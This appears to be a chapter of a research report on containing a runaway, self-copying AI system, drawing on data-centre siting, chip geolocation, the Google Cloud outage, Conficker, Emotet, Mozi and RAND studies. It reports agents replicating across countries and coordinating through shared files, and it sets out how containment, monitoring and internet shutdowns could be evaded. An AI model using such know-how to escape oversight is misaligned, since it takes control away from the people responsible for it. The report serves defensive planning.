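The redesign still allows some high-risk jobs to use a service that supplies stored web content. Agents could use this service as another message board if they can see each other's requests. In July, one agent discovered the others by noticing their requests in the repository's stored files, so keeping each agent's request records separate may be as important as blocking the internet.

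## Where large AI sites are, and whether separation contains a fault

OpenAI could have ended the July attack at any time because the models ran on its own machines. To stop a runaway system elsewhere, people must know which machines it is using and be able to reach them. That would be fairly easy if nearly all AI computing took place at a few enormous sites. Such sites are easy to find, but they hold only a small part of the world's AI chips.

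### Building where the power is

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use it. In September 2026 it was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked, with about 946 megawatts of IT power (the capacity available to computing hardware, excluding cooling). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* compares this with the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average.

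Which AI site is largest changes often. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, grew to 1,037 megawatts on October 19. Colossus 2 has since regained first place, with 1,246 megawatts in Epoch AI's latest figures.

Companies choose places where they can get this much electricity quickly. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power. North America accounts for 80% of the power proposed in 2025.

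Companies have little reason to build elsewhere to reduce network delay. Memphis is about 1,500 km from New York, so a round trip over straight fibre takes 15 milliseconds, roughly the time a leading model takes to generate one or two tokens.

### Finding a site from above

A data centre of this size is almost impossible to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish one from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Local governments also publish building and air-quality permits, and grid operators announce large new customers. When Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for newly cleared land. They then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

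The number and size of the cooling units also give an estimate of how much power the computers can use:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

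Epoch used such images, together with company filings, to reconstruct the growth of Colossus 2:

| Date | Evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 MW |
| September 8, 2025 | 121 cooling units installed, gas turbines not fully connected | 0 MW |
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First large array of cooling fans working | 490 MW |
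| June 15, 2026 | More cooling and turbines, and a company filing | 946 MW |

The October figure comes from a filing that describes 210 megawatts of computing power. Epoch took this to cover only the servers with AI chips and multiplied it by 1.14 to include the other computing equipment. The 121 cooling units visible in September could have supported about 200 megawatts, so the two kinds of evidence agree fairly well.

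The method is less reliable for judging what is inside a building. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of computing capacity at a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, by 45% after revising its estimate of the chip mix, though its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. Even for power, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

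### What people can do with an address

Once officials know where a site is, they can send inspectors. But they may not know whose models are running there, because contracts between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret. Satellite images cannot show whether one of those models is misbehaving, and the images arrive slowly. The latest image on Epoch AI's August 2026 page on Colossus 2 was from June 23, seven weeks earlier, while the agents in Palisade's experiment needed less than an hour to make each copy.

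People could also cut off a site's power or network links. Disconnecting the public grid might not be enough, since large data centres have backup generators and some have their own power plants. Colossus 2 has batteries, as well as turbines in another state. Cutting the network links would stop a model from acting remotely, but the computers would keep running and other customers would lose service. The owner's staff could act far more precisely than outsiders, by shutting down particular machines.

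A hostile state might attack the site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments already have ways to disable a rival's dangerous AI project, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter countries from racing for dominance, much as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack. They recommend building AI infrastructure far from population centres, but Colossus 2 is in a large city.

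This argument is about deterrence between states, and it applies best to a large training project that needs one particular site. It applies less well to a runaway system whose model is already trained. Anthropic alone uses at least six of the sites in Epoch AI's data, and those sites have three different owners. If several of them were running the same model, destroying one would not stop the others.

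### The chips outside the largest sites

Epoch AI compares sites with different hardware by counting how many Nvidia H100 GPUs would match each site's peak speed. Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.475 million H100s. It has about 8% of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at the 99 sites Epoch tracks.

Its share of all AI computing is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. If power is a fair guide to computing capacity, that share is 8% of 46%, or just under 4%.

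Chip sales give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, and expected the total to roughly triple in 2026. That would make about 48 million by the end of the year:

| | H100 equivalents | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 3% |
| The next four largest sites | 3.4 million | 7% |
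| Everything else | 43 million | 90% |

The world total is uncertain because nobody knows how much time passes between a chip's sale and its installation. A longer delay would lower the total to about 36 million working H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and raise Colossus 2's share to 4%.

The largest site's share of the world's AI computing capacity does not seem to be increasing much. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The world total has been growing almost as fast.

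A runaway system that lost access to its developer's computers would have to find other chips to run on. At the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. The other half, about 8 million H100 equivalents, would match the speed of a million servers with eight H100s each. One such server can run GLM-5.2. However, nearly all of these chips belong to someone who is using them or renting them out, and many are behind firewalls.

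Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its location. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of the capacity outside the leading AI developers is therefore on clouds whose owners can close a customer's account. Supply has also tightened. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, which Epoch AI attributes to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. That increase would matter much less to an agent that needs eight GPUs than to a company renting 100,000.

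Chips outside the leading companies may become a smaller share of the world's total. In a deliberately simple example from Epoch, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's capacity, grow a third faster than the total, and have about 80% within five years. The remaining fifth of a much larger total would still be far more than a runaway system needed.

Looking for unusual power use would not reveal such a system. A thousand copies of a model, each running on eight H100 equivalents, would use about 7 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity. Epoch generally tracks US sites only if they will reach about 100 megawatts, and it can easily miss smaller ones. The copies would also probably be in more than one building, and a hijacked server may have been drawing almost as much power before the break-in.

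Rahman describes a similar problem for officials looking for a secret training run spread across many sites. They could not find the small sites by their heat or electricity use, so they would have to rely on network monitoring and people on the ground. Even if they found a site, they might not be able to prove it was part of the run.

### Using delay to locate a chip

Governments that want to know where small groups of chips are could make use of network delay. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so the time it takes sets a limit on how far away the sender can be. A check could work like this:

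1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

The greatest possible distance is then

distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

In glass fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. A careful inspector would use 150 km, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, because someone cheating could send the reply by radio.

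Suppose that a company says its chips are in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which has several large data centres, and that the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. If a chip replies in 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away. It can't be in China, since even the southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. But the 600 km circle also includes Singapore itself and part of Indonesia, so the check does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

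If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, the limit would be 4,500 km, and the circle would include Shanghai. The chip might still be in Johor Bahru, because busy routers, an indirect cable route or slow calculation of the signature could have delayed the reply. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit. As a rule of thumb, internet delay is 2.1 times the minimum for fibre, so a chip 1,000 km away would usually reply in 21 milliseconds. The inspector could then conclude only that the chip was within 3,150 km.

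Inspectors can tighten the limit by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, since congestion varies. They can also put servers closer to the expected location, or use several servers and find where their circles overlap.

Cheating is difficult because any trick that adds delay makes the chip seem farther away. A smuggler who used a relay in Singapore to forward the question to a chip in Shanghai would still have to wait for the signal to go there and back. The smuggler could succeed by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a device near the server, so the check is only as trustworthy as the hardware that protects the key.

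Here the delay helps the defenders, and money cannot remove it. Officials can use the check to narrow down where the hardware is, but not to find out what the chip is running. If a runaway system took over a properly registered server in Johor Bahru, every test would still locate the server correctly. Location checks would help more against smuggling, and against a developer who hides chips to train in secret.

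Hendrycks and colleagues call adding location functions to chip firmware a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear limits and criteria for success. They consider it much harder to enforce export controls and to get countries to share reports of suspicious shipments. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a check based partly on reply times, but customers could choose whether to install the software, and smugglers presumably would not install it.

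### One policy change, every region

Spreading computers over many distant sites is also a standard way to keep a service running. If a flood or power cut disables one site, the others can take over. But this separation doesn't always stop a fault from spreading between sites, and it might not stop a runaway system either. In the Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025, a fault reached all the sites almost at once, even though they were far apart.

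Google Cloud rents out computers and software in many regions around the world. Like other cloud services, it has a control plane, the shared software that configures and directs its machines. One part, Service Control, reads the quotas (usage limits) and other policies that apply to customers' requests. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database, but the information in those databases is copied worldwide almost instantly, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted.

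On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, as it normally does. The code contained a mistake, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. Nobody made one during the release, so Google saw no problem.

That change came two weeks later. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), a policy with accidentally blank fields entered the regional databases at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time and spread worldwide "within seconds". In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, tried to use data that did not exist and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

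| Time after the policy change | Event |
|---|---|
| Within seconds | Service Control begins crashing in every region |
| Within 2 minutes | Google's engineers are investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They have found the cause |
| Within 40 minutes | They have deployed a switch that bypasses the faulty check |
| About 2 hours | Most regions have recovered |
| About 7.5 hours | The incident ends |

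The first three entries come from BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, and the bypass time comes from Cybersecurity News. In its shorter report on the outage, BTW Media counts more than 50 affected services, including Vertex AI, which customers use to run AI models. One region in the central United States took longer to recover than most because its database was overloaded, perhaps by all the copies of Service Control restarting at once.

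Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and they had a bypass ready because the developers had included one with the new code. The bypass still lagged the fault by up to 40 minutes, and recovery took far longer.

### Why distant regions failed together

The regions were separate buildings with separate copies of the software, but the copies were identical and read the same data. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* points out that Google designed the database, Spanner, to keep distant data centres up to date in real time. Spanner copied the bad policy as it would any other.

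Extra sites help with local faults but not with faults that affect every site. Suppose a service has three regions, and each has a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day for local reasons such as a power cut. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing all three together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a one-in-10,000 chance each day of a software fault that takes down every region. A complete failure becomes about 100 times as likely, and adding a fourth region or moving the regions farther apart would barely reduce that risk.

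The stolen login at Hugging Face and the shared repository at OpenAI had linked supposedly separate systems in much the same way.

### Delay as a safety measure

Google could have limited the outage by making the policy spread more slowly. In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to a small part of a system, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then continue. They often control this with a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on or off in each region without another release. The new quota check had neither a feature flag nor the error handling that would have let Service Control reject a blank field without crashing.

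If Google had divided its regions into five groups and updated one group every 30 minutes, the policy would have reached the last group after two hours. The engineers found the cause within ten minutes, so they could have stopped the change while it affected only the first group.

Waiting between stages catches a fault only if the fault appears during the wait. Google released the code in stages, but the mistake stayed dormant for two weeks, and the policy change that triggered it was not released in stages. A company therefore has to stage changes to data and settings as well as to code, and to test what happens when the new code actually runs.

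Staging delays changes, so companies do not use it for everything. Google copies quota settings immediately because they apply worldwide, and a customer could exceed a new limit in regions that had not yet received it. Delay is a worse problem for security repairs. If an emergency repair also took two hours to reach every region, an agent that needed 30 to 60 minutes to copy itself could double in number two to four times during that period. Skipping the stages would be faster, but a mistake in the repair could then cause an outage like Google's. Developers can reduce this trade-off by installing an off switch beforehand. Google's developers had done so, but the switch still took about half an hour to deploy after engineers found the cause.

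### An accident is easier to stop than an attack

The outage is good evidence that sites can fail together even when they are far apart, but it is weaker evidence about a runaway AI system, because nothing in the outage was trying to spread or to avoid the engineers.

An attack could have been much harder to detect. Service Control crashed immediately and publicly, so the engineers knew within two minutes that something was wrong. An intruder who wanted lasting control would make a change that left the service working. If engineers used a staged rollout, the intruder could write code that behaved normally until it had reached every region. Stuxnet's developers expected operators to monitor the plant, so they had the worm replay normal sensor readings to them. An intruder might also disable the off switch first.

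In another way, though, the accident was more dangerous than most attacks would be, because the bad policy came from an automated update that already had permission to change settings worldwide. A runaway system would first have to obtain that permission, which may be very difficult. The outage shows how fast a bad change can spread after that step, but provides no evidence about how a runaway system would get that far. Failures that stay within one region also get much less attention than global ones, so a single famous outage cannot show how often separation works.

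Defenders can also use a control plane's reach. If a runaway system rented machines in ten countries from one cloud provider, the provider could suspend the account everywhere at once, just as Google's engineers could bypass the faulty check in every region. This would be less effective if the system used ten providers, or servers it had broken into. The provider would also need a command that stops the machines, because rejecting requests, as Google's services did during the outage, does not by itself switch off a machine that is already running.

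## Conficker: acting against machines in many countries

A cloud provider can suspend an account in every country at once because it controls all the machines involved, but nobody has that power over millions of computers with separate owners. Defenders faced this problem when a worm called Conficker began to spread in November 2008. It reached computers in nearly every country and linked them into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that an attacker controls. National borders did not slow the worm, but the people trying to stop it needed help from more than 100 countries.

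### A new list of addresses every day

The attackers needed a way to send instructions to the infected computers. Earlier botnets had used a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of addresses every day. The attackers used the same formula, so they knew each list in advance and had to register only one address on it to reach the infected computers. Defenders could also work out the formula, but they had to block every address on the list.

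The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government that draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders, describes how the list grew. The first version of the worm produced 250 addresses a day under five endings, such as .com and .org. The second used eight endings, including China's .cn. The third, which researchers identified in late February 2009, produced 50,000 addresses a day under 110 or 116 endings (the study gives both figures), most of them national.

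Each computer infected with the third version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so about 1% of those computers would have contacted any one address that the defenders missed that day. That could have been enough to spread an update, because the infected computers could also pass updates to each other.

An organisation called a registry controls the addresses under each ending. Three companies ran the first five endings, so at first the defenders had few people to persuade. The longer list required more than 100 registries to cooperate and also made mistakes more likely. If there is a 99% chance on any given day that all the listed addresses under one ending are blocked, the chance that every listed address is blocked that day is 92% with eight endings and 33% with 110.

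### Getting the registries to agree

In early February 2009, security researchers, registries and Microsoft met in Atlanta and agreed on a joint response. They became known as the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses worldwide, waived its fees for registering the addresses that the worm checked for instructions. By February 12, the group had registered every address on the worm's lists for the next ten days. The worm had been checking for instructions since November 26, so this defence took 11 weeks to organise, although a few researchers had been registering addresses on their own.

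The third version was due to start using its longer list on April 1, which left the group less than three weeks to organise the national registries. ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own account, reports that some registries would not block addresses without a court order. Because the list changed daily, even a one-day wait for a court could hinder the response. A few registries said that blocking the addresses would violate national regulations, and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

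The group had worried about getting China's cooperation, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that China took over addresses that already had owners, without investigating them first. That would have caused serious protest in most countries.

The vast majority of registries cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked the worm's addresses. Legal borders therefore slowed this part of the defence less than one might expect. But the arrangement depended on volunteers and goodwill, and some national registries later said they would stop taking part. Piscitello concludes that blocking addresses in this way "does not scale", because attackers can always add more addresses.

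The attackers also got updates past the group. In March, the group failed to register two or three addresses (the Rendon Group gives both numbers), which let some computers upgrade to the third version. Nearly a million computers upgraded in all. About a week after April 1, the attackers sent another update, which installed spam software and a fake antivirus program. It travelled directly between infected computers, so blocking 50,000 addresses a day did not stop it.

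### Millions of computers left to clean

Blocking the addresses kept most infected computers from receiving instructions but left the worm on them. Conficker accepted only code signed with the attackers' secret key, so defenders could not use its update system to remove it. Owners had to clean their own computers, sometimes with help from their internet providers.

Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected computers in October 2009. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million were still infected six years after defenders took control of the worm's addresses. If the two figures are comparable, the number of infected computers halved roughly every 21 months.

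Some governments and internet providers had set up national centres to warn the owners of infected computers and help them remove malware. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared. Much of the difference between countries came from their level of technological development and use of unlicensed software. The study may understate what the centres could do in an emergency, since some internet providers may have judged that cleaning up a disabled botnet was not worth the effort.

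Borders may also have protected the attackers. The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect that its author wanted to avoid breaking local law. The FBI and police in several other countries did not arrest people linked to the fake antivirus scheme until 2011.

### Emotet: seizing the servers

Police did better against Emotet, a criminal botnet that spread through email and installed other malware. Its infected computers received commands from servers that police could find and seize. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (January 27, 2021) reported that investigators had taken control of these servers. Authorities in eight countries took part: Canada, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

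According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), the operation took about 700 control servers offline. Two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. The botnet had compromised more than a million systems.

The police then used the seized servers to send a file to infected computers that contacted them. The file disconnected each computer from the botnet but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* (2021). Eight countries could act on computers in many others because those computers were already running commands from the servers.

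Preparing the Emotet takedown took much longer than organising the Conficker blocks. Germany's federal police began investigating Emotet in August 2018, about 29 months before the takedown. Even then, some servers remained out of legal reach. SC Media quotes James Shank of the security company Team Cymru, who said that Emotet's activities were not illegal in some countries unless their own citizens were victims. His company helped block parts of the network that the authorities could not seize. The US Department of Justice also had to notify authorities in more than 50 countries about hundreds of compromised internet addresses.

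KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reports that a public tracker listed 98 active Emotet control servers before the operation and 20 afterwards. A new version of Emotet began to spread in November 2021, less than ten months after the operation.

A ten-month interruption would be very useful against a runaway AI system, but 29 months would be far too long to prepare for it. In Palisade's experiment, an agent copied itself across four countries in under three hours. Police would need most of the legal and technical arrangements in place before such an incident began.

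### One government and one company

In June 2026, the US government cut off worldwide access to two AI models through an order to a single company. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to make them available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

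Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

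Few people had to agree to the order. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and were not legally required to. The government also did not need help from the countries where Anthropic's customers lived. Customers send their prompts to remote computers that run the model, so Anthropic could end the service everywhere without touching a customer's machine.

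An order like this would not stop a copy of the weights already abroad. If someone had put Fable's weights on a server in another country before June 12, the order would have cut off paying customers but left that copy running. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The US government might still be able to shut down some copies abroad through the owners of the hardware. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity are all American, and the government could order them to turn off particular machines in their foreign data centres. It would need another government's help to shut down a server owned by a foreign company. Location checks on chips could help officials work out which government to ask.

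The June order is also an easy case because Anthropic complied. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick had applied laws about transferring sensitive technology to the mere use of a model, which raises legal questions. A company that challenged a similar order in court might delay it. The ban on access by foreign employees could also slow an emergency response if the company needed them to investigate.

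### Copies without a centre

If a runaway system has spread full copies of itself, there may be no central server to seize and no company that can switch them all off. Mozi, a botnet of hijacked routers and other internet-connected devices, shows how hard such a network can be to remove, because each infected device stores the malware and can pass it to others.

In late 2023, someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, used Mozi's own network to send out a program that shut down the original malware and replaced it. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day. An earlier study had found about 17,000 a day in 2022. If the two counts are comparable, the shutdown attempt and the passage of time together reduced the number by only about a quarter. The devices kept infecting others through old flaws,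 apparently without anyone directing them.

Large AI models would be easier to remove in one respect, since they need GPUs that few household devices have. But an AI agent could look for new ways to spread when defenders blocked the old ones, as Conficker's creators did. The agent also might not have an update system through which defenders could send a shutdown program.

### Deciding when there is an emergency

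In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how governments and companies should respond if they lose control of an AI system. They found that governments and companies had not agreed on the best warning signs, and that there was no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

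OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its hacking test continue after an alert is an example of the second problem. Similar uncertainty between governments could cause much longer delays, since officials would first have to persuade another country that the emergency was real.

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies write rules for escalating an incident and practise using them. They also call for shared definitions, closer international coordination and containment measures that companies can apply quickly. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

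A separate exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* project asked participants to advise a US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was behind the attack before they could work out the international response. This would be difficult if the agents were running on hijacked servers in several countries.

### Shutting down the internet

If copies had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider more extreme measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

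The aim of an internet shutdown would be to prevent the copies from spreading further or coordinating. Vermeer considers three methods:

| Method | What it would require | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | Routes through smaller or private networks |
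| Shut down the servers at the top of the internet's naming system | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Stored records for about a day, and numerical addresses after that |
| Disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet | Action at more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

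The second method looks the most practical because it involves so few organisations, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But it would be fairly easy for an AI system to get around. The naming system converts names that people can remember into the numerical addresses that computers use, and a program can store those addresses. The Conficker botnet could already pass updates without looking up a name.

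Cutting the busiest connections could slow the copying of large models considerably. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. If this left a runaway system with a 1-megabit-per-second link, sending the 119-gigabyte weights from Palisade's experiment would take 11 days. But a one-kilobyte command would still take less than a hundredth of a second to transmit, so the system could continue to direct other machines. Copies already running would also survive, and defenders would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

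Banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run factories and power plants all use the internet. Vermeer expects that shutting it down without preparation would cause massive economic damage and significant harm to human well-being, depending on what failed and for how long.

### Nuclear pulses and hunter AIs

Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground by producing an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse could peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But buildings provide shielding, and a windowless one with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed.

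A single explosion would produce a field above 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this is workable, and says cutting the power to particular data centres would be better if defenders knew where the system was.

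Vermeer's third option is to release AI programs that copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue system. Some would use up its computing power, while others would find and delete its copies. Defenders could give their programs whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal its hardware. He considers this more likely to work than the other two options, but it is still speculative. A program capable of defeating the rogue system might also escape human control.

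Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so preventing such a crisis is essential. He assumes an extreme case in which the system threatens humanity and could survive without human maintenance, and he leaves out local measures such as segmenting networks or cutting power to individual data centres. His conclusion is therefore not a reason to think that those measures would fail against a less capable system with only a few copies.

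He also recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, so that each can act quickly on the machines in its own territory. ICANN made a small change of this kind after Conficker, creating a fast procedure for excusing registries of general domain endings such as .com from parts of their contracts during an attack, so the next group of defenders would not have to negotiate those exceptions from scratch.
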